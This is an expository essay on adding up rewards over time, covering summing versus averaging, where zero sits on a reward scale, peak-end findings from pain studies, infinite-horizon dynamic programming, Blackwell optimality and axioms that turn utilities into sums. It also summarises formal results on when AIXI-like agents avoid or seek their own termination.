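If we subtract 8 from every day's reward, making, melting and remaking yields 2, -8 and 2, for a total of -4, while stopping after Monday yields 2. This reverses the ranking by total, although the clips are the same as before. The averages are now -1⅓ and 2. Both have fallen by 8, so stopping still has the higher average.

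Adding a constant $c$ to every step of a $T$-step process adds $cT$ to the total but $c$ to the average. A positive $c$ therefore raises the totals of longer processes more, and a negative $c$ lowers them more. In this example, the longer plan's total is 10 higher and it runs for two more days, so subtracting more than 5 a day reverses the ranking by total.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't permit this subtraction, because the subtraction takes 24 from a three-day history and only 8 from a one-day history. If we want to add up rewards over histories of different lengths, we need a reason for where we put zero.

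### Short happy lives and long dull ones

In *Aggregating utility across time*, Schwarz argues that rationality requires neither summing nor averaging. Against summing, he compares a short, happy life with a very long, barely tolerable one. If the short life is a single stage worth 10 and the long life is eleven stages worth 1 each, the long life has the higher total, but Schwarz thinks it is surely not irrational to prefer the short one. The ranking by total also depends on the zero point, because subtracting 2 from every stage changes the totals to 8 for the short life and -11 for the long one.

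Averaging avoids both problems but creates others. A long life in which every stage is worth -10 has a better average than a short life of one stage worth -11. Or suppose a life of six stages worth 10 each can continue with either one miserable stage of -5 or three acceptable stages of 3 each. The average is $55/7\approx7.9$ with the miserable stage and $69/9\approx7.7$ with the acceptable ones, so averaging favours the miserable stage. A commenter on *Timeline Utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that in population ethics, adding more bad lives improves a negative average as long as they are less bad than that average. Similarly, a clip agent whose only day so far scored -10 could raise its average to -9 by arranging another day at -8.

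Total and average can also disagree when chance alone determines the length. In Schwarz's example, a fair coin lands overnight, and a person wakes up not knowing the result. If it landed heads, they die soon after waking; if tails, they live a long time. They want their beliefs to be accurate, and the penalty for each day is the squared distance between their confidence in heads and the truth. Let $x$ be their confidence in heads on waking, and suppose heads means one day of life and tails means nine.

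Suppose first that they never learn the result. The expected total penalty is

$$\tfrac12(1-x)^2+\tfrac12\cdot 9x^2$$

which is smallest at $x=0.1$. They should wake up nearly sure of tails, because a mistake about tails would last for nine days. Suppose instead that they learn the result after the first day, and that the average penalty is what counts. Tails then contributes an error on only one day in nine, and the expected average penalty is

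$$\tfrac12(1-x)^2+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{x^2}{9}$$

which is smallest at $x=0.9$. They should now be nearly sure of heads. The coin is fair, so both answers look wrong.

For practical decisions, Schwarz proposes giving a utility to the whole sequence of stages, without assuming that it splits into a part for each stage. This utility measures how strongly the agent, when making its first choice, prefers that sequence to others. This allows an agent to prefer a short happy life to a long dull one and to care about the order of events. The proposal fits the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which applies to whole histories, and it doesn't need a special zero point.

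Assigning a utility to every sequence of stocks takes a lot of work. With anything from 0 to 10 clips on each of three days, there are $11^3=1{,}331$ possible sequences, whereas a sum needs only 33 numbers, one for each stock on each day. Nor does this method help an agent that doesn't yet know which sequences it prefers. Schwarz's argument shows that an agent may reject the sum, but an agent that cares about the sum can use it as its utility for sequences without breaking any of his rules.

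### Giving zero a meaning

The best defence of summing is that zero need not be arbitrary. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin compare pleasure and pain with heat and cold, because both scales have a distinctive neutral point: "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" on the first and "neither hot nor cold" on the second. Different stimuli can produce the neutral experience. If someone keeps each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral experience is the same in each case, so they use it as the zero.

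Their first axiom is that adding a neutral period to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged. Together with further axioms about how better moments improve an episode, this implies that total utility is a sum over time, or an integral if time is continuous. We can still multiply all the values by a positive number, but we can't subtract 8 from each, because a neutral day would then count as bad.

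A fixed zero also tells us how to weigh good periods against bad ones. If pleasure of average intensity $a$ lasts for a time $s$, and pain of average intensity $b$ lasts for a time $t$, the total is $as-bt$. This is positive only if

$$\frac{a}{b}>\frac{t}{s}$$

If ten clips stay on the shelf from Monday to Wednesday, Monday and Wednesday are good days and Tuesday is a bad one. The total is positive if Tuesday is less than twice as intense as each good day, and 0 if it is exactly twice as intense, as in the previous section.

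Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) support summing with the example of painful daily injections. If we agree that the difference between nine injections and seven is the pain of two more injections, we have accepted that the pains add up. This is plausible for injections, which are alike and have little effect on each other. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin admit that it fails for outcomes in general. For example, how much someone enjoys a strenuous walk in the afternoon depends on whether they played tennis in the morning. The three authors reply that the numbers should measure how the walk feels after the tennis has had its effect.

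The neutral point answers Schwarz's objection about rescaling, but not his objection about the long dull life. If each stage of that life is slightly better than neutral, enough stages will outweigh any short happy life. Anyone who can't accept this has to reject adding up the stages. The neutral point also doesn't help with a clip counter, which has no feelings to measure. Its designer has to decide whether a day without clips is worth the same as no day at all. If it is, both should have a reward of 0, and making, melting and remaking clips is better than stopping, with a total of 20 compared with 10.

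### Agents that can end their own rewards

Putting the zero of the reward scale in the wrong place can drastically change an agent's behaviour. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study theoretical agents related to AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions. They allow the probabilities in the agent's model of the world to add up to less than 1, and interpret the shortfall as the probability of dying.

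The agent calculates the value of an action by multiplying each possible future reward by its probability and adding up the results. Death adds nothing to this sum, so the agent provably behaves exactly as if death were a state that it can never leave and that always gives a reward of 0, even though nobody wrote that 0 into its model.

Two results follow for an agent that knows its true environment:

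- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. Such an action has value 0, and the proof assumes that some other action has a value different from 0, which must then be positive.
- If rewards are always negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available. All other actions have values below 0.

When death implicitly has a reward of 0, an agent whose other rewards lie between 0 and 1 treats death as the worst possible outcome. Subtracting 1 from those rewards, so that they lie between -1 and 0, makes it treat death as the best. Such a shift ordinarily changes nothing, but here the reward for death stays at 0 while the others change. Adding an explicit death state to the model, with a reward that shifts along with the others, removes the effect.

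Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safeguard, since an agent that wants to end itself would do so once it became capable enough, instead of making itself more powerful. They add that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. A learning agent also has trouble estimating its risk of dying. The more risks it survives, the more confident it becomes that its environment is safe, because it can't learn from its own death, the one event that would prove otherwise.

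The reasoning behind both theorems also applies to an agent whose reward is positive on some days and negative on others, although neither theorem covers that case. An agent that maximises total reward should end the process when the best total it can still collect is below 0, so one bad day isn't enough reason to stop. If the clip agent can melt its clips, it can expect 0 on Tuesday and 10 on Wednesday, so it continues. If its ten clips are permanent and Tuesday counts double, it can expect $-20+10=-10$ and should stop on Monday night. An agent that looked only at the sign of the next reward would also stop when Tuesday was worth -5 and Wednesday 10, forgoing a total of 5.

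An agent that maximises its average reward continues only if further days would average more than the days so far. After earning 10 on Monday, the clip agent can expect at best 5 a day from the other two days, so it stops even though both days are at least neutral. If it had earned nothing on Monday, it would have continued. Its decision depends on rewards it has already received, which a total maximiser can ignore. To plan by backward induction, it would have to include the total reward and number of days so far in the state.

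### How people score their own experiences

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin separate several things that the word "utility" can mean when it refers to pleasure and pain:

- Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels, as the person reports it at the time.
- Remembered utility is how good or bad the person afterwards judges the whole episode to have been.
- Total utility is what we get by combining the instant utilities according to a rule, which in their theory is a sum over time.
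- Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in the person's choices.

Economists usually infer utility from choices, but these four measures can differ. The paper imagines a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between the toasters, although they feel very different to use.

People with normal memories can make similar errors. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, one hand stayed in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand did the same, then stayed in for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which still hurt. Half the students had the short trial first. The students expected from the start to do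 a third trial, and after the second they chose which of the first two to repeat.

Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, even though the short one involved less total pain. The students had recorded their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a second experiment without continuous ratings, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial. Most students in the first experiment could say correctly which trial had lasted longer, but knowing this had little to do with their choice.

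The researchers explain the result by the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, and duration has little effect. In an earlier study, participants read series of discomfort ratings that supposedly came from somebody else, and judged 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The longer series has more total discomfort, 19 compared with 15, but its peak-end score is 6 instead of 8. Its plain average is also lower, 4.75 compared with 5, so we can't tell from this example alone whether people use the peak and the end or simply average.

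Fredrickson and Kahneman found the same pattern with short films. The correlation between the peak-end average and people's later ratings was 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for that average, film length had almost no correlation with the ratings. In another experiment, people heard ten seconds of unpleasant noise at 78 decibels, and the same noise followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. When asked which to hear again, they tended to choose the longer noise, and this did not change over ten decisions, five of which were between a long noise and a short one.

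### Colonoscopies and later tests

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory concerns colonoscopy, an often painful examination of the bowel. In a study of Toronto patients who reported their pain every minute, the peak-end average had a correlation of 0.67 with their later rating of the procedure. Duration had a correlation of only 0.03 with that rating, although the procedures varied greatly in length.

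In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then tested whether a gentler ending would improve patients' memory of the procedure. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument still for up to three minutes before removing it. On scales from 0 to 10, patients with the longer ending reported less pain in the last three minutes (1.7 versus 2.5) and later rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 versus 4.9).

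The colonoscopy trial is weaker evidence that patients prefer more pain to less, because total pain was roughly equal in the two groups. The extended procedures were only about a minute longer on average, and that group happened to report slightly less pain earlier on. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 for the extended group and 99 for the other. The cold-water experiment is better evidence because each student experienced both trials. The effect of the extended colonoscopy on behaviour was also uncertain. Over about five years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the other group returned for another colonoscopy, a difference that chance could easily explain. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings.

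Patients' average pain in this trial correlated more strongly with their later ratings (0.56) than their peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) did. Later research also suggests that people often remember something close to an average. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), found a large peak-end effect that held up across the conditions they examined. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, report that the meta-analysis covered 174 effect sizes and found an overall correlation of 0.58, with essentially no effect of duration. The overall average predicted memories about as well as the peak and the end did. Li and colleagues also cite studies of whole days and holidays in which the average predicted memories better.

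All the experiments that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin reviewed used episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout, which is a serious limitation for studying rewards that change sign. When an episode has both good and bad parts, it isn't clear which moment is the peak. In *The Retrospective Evaluation of Positive and Negative Affect*, Ganzach and Yaor (2024) predict that when people rate how positive an experience was, its end matters more and its peak matters less than when they rate how negative it was, because people remember negative information better.

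Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film that begins with a scientific triumph and ends with a killing. The students rated how positive or negative each part felt. Their best moments averaged 7.3, their worst 2.4 and the ending about 3.8. The peak-end rule predicts an overall rating of about 5.5 if the peak is the best moment and about 3.1 if it is the worst. The students' overall ratings right after the film averaged 5.9. Across individual students, the average rating of all the parts predicted the overall rating better than the peak and the end did. The study used one film and a small group, but its mix of good and bad moments is closer to the clip agent's good and bad days than the cold-water experience is.

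### Whether the memory should count

These experiments show that people don't remember an experience by adding up its pleasure and pain over time. They don't settle whether people ought to add them up, since someone could believe on reflection that the shape of an experience matters more than its length. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the students who repeated the long trial made a mistake. The students gave no reason for wanting the extra 30 seconds, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after the first 60 seconds. When people see descriptions of both trials side by side, they almost always choose the shorter one.

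People can also neglect duration when the total is an amount of money and zero has an obvious meaning. In an experiment in *The Hedonics of Debt*, the researchers raised the total cost of a car loan by changing one part at a time, until the car cost 40% more than its retail price. People became much less willing to buy when the monthly payments or the final payment grew, but making the loan longer had no significant effect. This seems unlikely to reflect a considered view about the value of a sequence, because the longer loan simply cost them more.

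If the cold-water choice is a mistake, it violates the principle that adding a painful period to an episode can't make the episode better. Averaging violates it too, since adding a milder pain at the end lowers the average pain. The sum obeys the principle, but so do many of the whole-sequence utilities that Schwarz allows, such as one that counts the worst moment twice. The principle therefore counts against maximising the average or the peak-end score, but it doesn't favour the sum over these other utilities.

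The memory of an experience can also matter in its own right. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) asks whether a doctor should prolong a patient's pain if the patient will then judge the whole episode less bad. In *Preferring more pain to less*, Perrett (1999) argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, Armitage (2025) sees a benefit if patients become more willing to return for screening, but objects that doctors would be adding pain without the patient's informed consent. Explaining why the procedure is being prolonged might also undo the effect.

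A total can count memories without giving them special authority, because remembering also happens at particular times and feels good or bad. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's example of an extended outcome is a safari together with the later evenings of slides and stories. Suppose an extra minute of mild discomfort lowers a patient's total by 2 units but leaves a gentler memory, which makes each later recollection of the procedure 0.1 units less unpleasant. Twenty recollections make up for the extra minute, or fewer if it also brings the patient back for a test that finds a cancer early. If the patient never thinks about the procedure again and would have returned anyway, the extra minute only lowers the total.

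## When there is no last day

Until now the clip agent's process has always ended, so its total reward has been a finite sum. Suppose instead that the days go on forever, and that each clip counts +1 on odd days and -1 on even days. If the agent makes ten clips on the first day and keeps them, its running total alternates between 10 and 0 forever, so this plan has no total reward to compare with another plan's.

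This can't happen if all the rewards have the same sign. If none is negative, the running total never falls, so it either approaches a finite limit or grows without bound. The same reasoning applies in reverse if none is positive. The total therefore always exists, though it may be infinite. An infinite total isn't very informative, since two plans can both have one even if the first earns twice as much every day.

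When the signs are mixed, we can add up the gains and losses separately. Let $r_t^+$ be the reward at time $t$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and let $r_t^-$ be the size of the loss if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The expected total is then

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}r_t\Big]=E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}r_t^+\Big]-E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}r_t^-\Big]$$

provided that at least one of the two sums on the right is finite. If both are infinite, the formula gives $\infty-\infty$, which has no value. Ten clips that exist for ever produce infinite gains and infinite losses.

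Feinberg's *Total Reward Criteria* surveys problems that meet the "General Convergence Condition", under which the expected sum of the gains is finite for every policy and every starting state. A process can meet this condition by ending at random. If the clip process has a 10% chance of ending each night, ten clips can't bring more than $10/(1-0.9)=100$ in expected gains. Discounting by 0.9 has the same effect on the sum.

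The condition also excludes some problems that seem to have an obvious answer. Yu (2014), in *On Convergence of Value Iteration for a Class of Total Cost Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of an agent that can repeat a cycle of states forever. If one step of the cycle earns a positive reward, the gains add up to infinity, even if every complete round makes a loss. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* handles such cases with a condition on whole cycles instead of single steps.

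### What a single sign guarantees

In *Negative dynamic programming* (1966), Strauch studied endless problems without positive rewards, and a year later the statistician David Blackwell studied endless problems without negative rewards. The two kinds of problem have different guarantees.

If no reward is negative, the best total for $T$ days approaches the best total for the endless process as $T$ grows. The agent can therefore find the value of each state by backward induction over increasingly long horizons. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (Peerzada, 2024) restates Blackwell's result that these values are the smallest nonnegative solution of the Bellman equation. We need "smallest" because, without discounting, adding the same constant to every state's value gives another solution.

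Even an agent that knows the correct values can end up with nothing, as one of Blackwell's examples shows. At stage $n$ the agent can take a prize of $2^n-1$, or it can gamble. The gamble has an even chance of ending the process with no prize, and otherwise leads to stage $n+1$. Gambling $k$ times before taking the prize has an expected value of

$$\frac{2^{n+k}-1}{2^k}=2^n-2^{-k}$$

so one more gamble is always slightly better. The value of stage $n$ is $2^n$, and the Bellman equation always favours gambling, but an agent that always gambles never takes a prize. An earlier example also had an agent that never collected its reward, but that agent's weights on future dates kept changing. This agent is time-consistent, and its problem is that there is no last stage at which it has to stop.

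If no reward is positive, this trap disappears. Yu's results imply that if every state has an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, always choosing such an action is optimal. Maitra and Sudderth (1990), in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming*, prove that even if some states have no such action, policies based only on the state and the date can come as close to the best value as we like.

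However, long finite horizons can now be misleading. In an example adapted from Maitra and Sudderth, the agent has to pay a fine of 1 but can first choose any number of days to wait. For any finite horizon, the agent can choose a later date and lose nothing before the horizon ends. The best total is therefore 0 for every finite horizon, but -1 for the endless process. According to Yu, this can't happen if there are no positive rewards and each state offers only finitely many actions.

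The date can also matter even when the rules never change. Peerzada describes a game, due to Donald Ornstein, in which the agent picks a number $n$ each round. With probability $1/n$ it loses 1 and the game ends; otherwise it picks again. An agent that always picks the same number is certain to lose eventually, but one that starts at 100 and doubles its number each round has at most a $1/100+1/200+1/400+\dots=1/50$ chance of ever losing.

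When rewards have mixed signs, finite horizons can give the wrong values even with only a few states and actions. Suppose an agent can borrow 1 unit once, on any day it chooses, and must pay back 2 the next day. If there is a last day, the agent borrows then and never repays, so its best total is 1 however distant that day is. If there is no last day, its best total is 0, which it gets by never borrowing, because it would have to repay more than it borrowed. Yu proves that backward induction over longer and longer horizons gives the right values if it starts from suitably pessimistic final values. In this example, counting an unpaid loan as a loss of 2 is enough.

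### What average reward leaves out

If the total doesn't exist, we could instead maximise the long-run average, which is the limit of the running total divided by the number of days so far. This loses some information. For example, the reward streams 1, −1, 1, −1, … and −1, 1, −1, 1, … both have a long-run average of 0, but the first has a higher running total on odd-numbered days and the same running total on even-numbered days.

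| Rewards | Running totals | Long-run average | Discounted total | Limit as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, -1, 1, -1, ... | 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | 0 | $1/(1+\gamma)$ | 1/2 |
| -1, 1, -1, 1, ... | -1, 0, -1, 0, ... | 0 | $-1/(1+\gamma)$ | -1/2 |

After its first reward, the stream that starts with 1 repeats itself with its signs reversed and one day later. Its discounted total $D$ therefore satisfies $D=1-\gamma D$, which gives $D=1/(1+\gamma)$.

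Both long-run averages are 0, because neither running total moves more than 1 away from 0. But the stream that starts with a gain is never behind the other, and it is 2 ahead after every odd-numbered day. The long-run average is unaffected by rewards on any finite number of days. An agent that loses a million on the first day and then earns 1 a day has the same average as one that earns 1 a day from the start.

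*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) describes a standard way to recover this information. A policy's "gain" is its long-run average reward, and its "bias" is the total amount by which its rewards exceed that average. If the running total of this excess keeps oscillating, the bias is the running total's average over time. The running totals 1, 0, 1, 0 average 1/2 and the running totals -1, 0, -1, 0 average -1/2, so the biases equal the limits in the table. An agent can use the bias to choose between policies with equal gains, and can break any remaining ties with a series of "higher-order biases".

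The whole series is equivalent to a simpler test, Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, for some $\gamma_0<1$, it is optimal for every discount factor between $\gamma_0$ and 1. The idea goes back to Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), which treated the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of the discounted one.

Suppose the clip agent can make ten permanent clips on a day of its choice. If it makes them on the first day, its discounted total is $10/(1+\gamma)$, which tends to 5 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If it makes them on the second day, its total tends to -5, and if it never makes any, its total is 0. All three plans have a long-run average of 0. Waiting until the third day gives $10\gamma^2/(1+\gamma)$, which also tends to 5 but is lower than the first-day total for every $\gamma$ below 1. The Blackwell-optimal choice is therefore to make the clips on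 the first day, although the limits alone don't distinguish it from the third.

Blackwell proved that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions, as Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille note in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*. The policy needs no randomness and depends only on the current state. The theorem covers the alternating clip schedule, because the state only has to include the number of clips and whether the day is odd or even. A schedule that never repeats may need a new state for every date, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

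### When the discount factor decides the sign

Discounting can change the sign of a total, even though it never changes the sign of a single reward. Suppose an action gives a reward of $-10$ today and $11$ tomorrow. With discount factor $\gamma$, its discounted total is $-10+11\gamma$, which is positive only if $\gamma$ exceeds $10/11$, or about 0.909. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should therefore refuse the action, and one with a factor of 0.95 should take it.

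A Blackwell-optimal agent accepts, but no single discount factor is close enough to 1 for every problem. If tomorrow's gain is 10.01, the agent needs a factor above 0.999 to accept. If the gain is exactly 10, refusing is best for every factor below 1.

When the signs change more than once, a more patient agent won't necessarily be more willing to accept. The stream -1, 5, -6 has the discounted total

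$$-1+5\gamma-6\gamma^2=-(1-2\gamma)(1-3\gamma)$$

which is positive only if $\gamma$ lies between 1/3 and 1/2. A very impatient agent refuses because of the initial cost, and a patient one refuses because of the final loss.

Some streams have no discounted total at all when the factor is close to 1. For 1, -2, 4, -8 and so on, the discounted total is

$$1-2\gamma+4\gamma^2-8\gamma^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1+2\gamma}$$

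but only if $\gamma$ is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the discounted rewards are 1, -1, 1, -1, and above 1/2 they grow without limit. The fraction on the right still has a value at $\gamma=1$, namely 1/3, but the actual running totals are 1, -1, 3, -5, 11. Blackwell optimality can't help here, because it relies on discounted totals for factors close to 1.

### Learning a Blackwell-optimal policy

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Blackwell optimality to AI models that reason step by step and receive a reward for a correct answer. Without discounting, a long correct answer earns the same reward as a short one. Discounting favours short answers, but too much of it also favours quick guesses. Suppose a model can give an answer that is right 80% of the time after one step, or one that is always right after three steps. The three-step answer is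 better only if $\gamma^2>0.8$, or $\gamma$ above about 0.894. A Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest average answer.

Learning such a policy from noisy rewards is harder. Boone and Tuynman consider two policies. The first has a long-run average of 2 and an extra reward early on, and the second has an average of $2+\theta$. If $\theta$ is even slightly positive, the second policy is better. If $\theta$ is exactly 0, the early reward makes the first better. An agent that estimates $\theta$ from data will almost never get exactly 0, so it may keep choosing the wrong policy however much data it collects.

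Their algorithm, HOPE, treats averages as tied if they are close enough, and then compares the policies' biases. It reduces this tolerance as data comes in, but slowly enough that random errors rarely break a real tie. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy falls to 0, provided the agent can get from any state to any other. (This excludes permanent clips.)

However, the agent may never know that it has found the right policy. Boone and Tuynman prove that a learning algorithm can stop after a finite time, with any desired confidence, if and only if the problem has a single "Bellman-optimal" policy. A policy is Bellman-optimal if the agent can't do better by deviating from it for one step, judged first by average reward and then by bias. The same limit applies to an agent that only wants the best average, because when two policies tie, a change in the problem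 too small to detect could make either one better.

### Adding up outcomes that have no order

Rewards over time at least come in a fixed order. Suppose the rewards on successive days are 1, -1/2, 1/3, -1/4 and so on. The gains alone add up to infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity, but the running total approaches about 0.693. If we rearranged the rewards so that two losses followed each gain, the running total would approach about 0.347. Other rearrangements could make it approach any number. But a rearranged stream would be a different history, and the dates determine which history the agent faces.

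The possible outcomes of a gamble have no such order. In the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. If this takes $n$ tosses, the player wins $2^n/n$ when $n$ is odd and loses that amount when $n$ is even. The payoffs are 2, -2, 8/3, -4 and so on. Multiplying them by their probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 gives 1, -1/2, 1/3 and -1/4, the same numbers as before. But here we could list the outcomes in any order without changing the gamble, so there is no reason to choose one total over another as the expected value. This problem arises even though every payoff is finite and the game is certain to end.

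Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that humanity's future may be a gamble of this kind. The argument assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived, that the values of lives add up, and that the best option has the highest expected total. Any chance that someone will ever play a Pasadena game for moral stakes is enough to make the expected total undefined. Wilkinson doesn't rely on this, because we might reasonably claim to know that nobody ever will.

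The main argument uses a model of the distant future in which life spreads out in clusters, so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. In any period, each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out. The total value is proportional to the number of years that all the clusters last, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. Wilkinson approximates the result with the "Aquila game", in which the probability density of a total value $v$ is

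$$p(v)=\frac{a}{b+|v|^{3/2}}$$

for some positive constants $a$ and $b$. For large values, making $v$ four times as large only halves the chance of a total at least that extreme. Larger and larger values therefore contribute more and more to the expected value, in both directions, and we again get $\infty-\infty$.

Any option with some chance of leading to such a future also has an undefined expected value. Expected value theory then can't rank saving a child's life today above doing nothing, even if the distant future is the same either way. Wilkinson accepts that the model is speculative and that good futures may be more likely than bad ones. But the problem remains even if the odds are uneven, or if we give the model only a small probability.

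Adding up the value date by date doesn't always avoid the problem. Suppose each cluster is as likely to found another as to die out. The expected number of clusters then stays constant, and since good and bad are equally likely, the expected value of each year is 0. The expected total up to any year is also 0, but the expected value of the whole future is undefined. Under the General Convergence Condition, these two calculations would have to agree. If good futures are even slightly more likely than bad ones, the expected total grows without limit as the years pass, and saving a life today adds nothing to an infinite total.

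Wilkinson's solution, Invariant Value Theory, sorts the possible outcomes from worst to best. It cuts off an equal small probability $\varepsilon$ at each end, takes the expected value of what remains, and then lets $\varepsilon$ shrink to 0:

$$IV(O)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0^+}\int_{\varepsilon}^{1-\varepsilon}v_O(P)\,dP$$

$v_O(P)$ is the value that lies a fraction $P$ of the way through option $O$'s outcomes. For the Aquila game, the two sides cancel, so the result is 0. If an option adds the value of one saved life to every outcome, its result is higher by that amount. Wilkinson compares lopsided gambles by applying the same procedure to the difference between the two options' values at each $P$.

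Cutting both ends at the same rate may seem arbitrary. Wilkinson replies that only equal rates always give a symmetric gamble the value at its centre. This is a good reason if we already think that gains and losses of equal size and probability should cancel. A more troubling consequence is that if the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance that it happens outweighs any finite benefit to people alive today.

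The version that compares lopsided gambles also violates Independence, so mixing each of two options with the same third option can change which of them is better. Wilkinson replies that any theory satisfying Independence in these cases must give up some other very plausible condition. An agent could satisfy Independence by maximising the expected value of a utility function that levels off for very large gains and losses, but it would then not value every extra unit of total reward equally.

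## The assumptions behind expected total reward, and which of them change breaks

Maximising expected total reward rests on two assumptions. The first is that an agent should maximise the expected value of some utility function, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms support. The second is that the utility of a history is a sum with one term for each step, which doesn't follow from those axioms. A change in the reward's sign can leave all four axioms satisfied and still make the second assumption false. It can also make what the agent wants on one day conflict with what it wants on the next, a problem that neither assumption covers.

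### What turns a utility function into a sum

Bowling and colleagues apply the four axioms to preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. One axiom, Independence, requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. This rules out a natural way of handling good and bad days.

Suppose a designer doesn't want to trade good days against bad ones. The agent must maximise the expected number of clips on Monday plus the expected number on Wednesday, while keeping the expected number on Tuesday to at most 5. Clips are permanent, and the agent can make ten on Monday ("early") or ten on Wednesday ("late").

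| Plan | Expected clips, Monday plus Wednesday | Expected clips on Tuesday | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 10 | No |
| Toss a coin between early and late | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| Early if the machine works on Monday, otherwise late | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| Toss the coin if the machine works on Monday, otherwise late | 12.5 | 2.5 | Yes |

The agent prefers tossing the coin to making the clips early, because making them early breaks the limit. But if there is a 50% chance that the machine won't work until Wednesday, as in the last two rows, both plans are within the limit and the agent prefers to make the clips early if it can. Adding the same third option to both plans has reversed the agent's preference, which violates Independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure, and note that such goals also lead an agent to change its plans. Once this agent finds that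 the machine works, making the clips early means an expected 10 clips on Tuesday, which would break the limit, so it tosses the coin instead. It changes its plan even though its goal hasn't changed and the original plan already allowed for this news.

To get from a utility function to a sum, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let $x$ be a single step, consisting of what the agent observes and does, and let $x\cdot A$ mean that step followed by $A$. For each $x$ there must be a number $\gamma(x)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

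$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}(x\cdot A)+\frac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}B\;\sim\;\frac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}(x\cdot B)+\frac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}A$$

The fractions are probabilities, and $\sim$ means that the agent is indifferent between the two gambles.

For example, let $x$ be an empty day, $A$ a day with ten clips and $B$ another empty day. If $\gamma(x)=1$, every probability is ½. The left gamble gives an even chance of an empty day followed by ten clips, or of a single empty day. The right gamble gives an even chance of two empty days, or of ten clips at once. An agent that is indifferent between the gambles doesn't mind whether the extra day comes before the good history or the bad one. If $\gamma(x)=0.9$, a day's delay reduces the value of ten clips from 10 to 9. The chance of getting the clips is then 10/19 in the left gamble, where they are delayed, and 9/19 in the right one, where they are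 not. The left gamble is worth $\frac{10}{19}\times9$ and the right one $\frac{9}{19}\times10$, which are equal.

The proof that this yields a sum is short. The first four axioms provide a utility function $u$, and we can choose its constant so that the empty history, in which nothing happens, has utility 0. Define the reward for a step as $r(x)=u(x)$, the utility of a history that contains only that step. Now let $A$ in the fifth axiom be any history $h$, and let $B$ be the empty history. Taking expected utilities and multiplying by $1+\gamma(x)$ gives

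$$u(x\cdot h)=r(x)+\gamma(x)\,u(h)$$

If we apply this equation to $h$, then to what remains of $h$, and so on, the utility of the whole history becomes a discounted sum of rewards. If $\gamma(x)$ is always 1, this sum is the total reward. Conversely, any discounted sum of this kind satisfies all five axioms. The rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive number. We can't add a constant to them, because zero now means "as good as nothing happening".

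Bowling and colleagues also prove that, if $\gamma(x)$ may exceed 1, the fifth axiom is equivalent to a simpler one from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, that putting the same step in front of two histories never changes which is better. Schwarz's occasional wine drinker, who prefers wine after a day without it and no wine after a day with it, violates this axiom. A sum of rewards can still represent their preferences if each step also records what they drank the day before.

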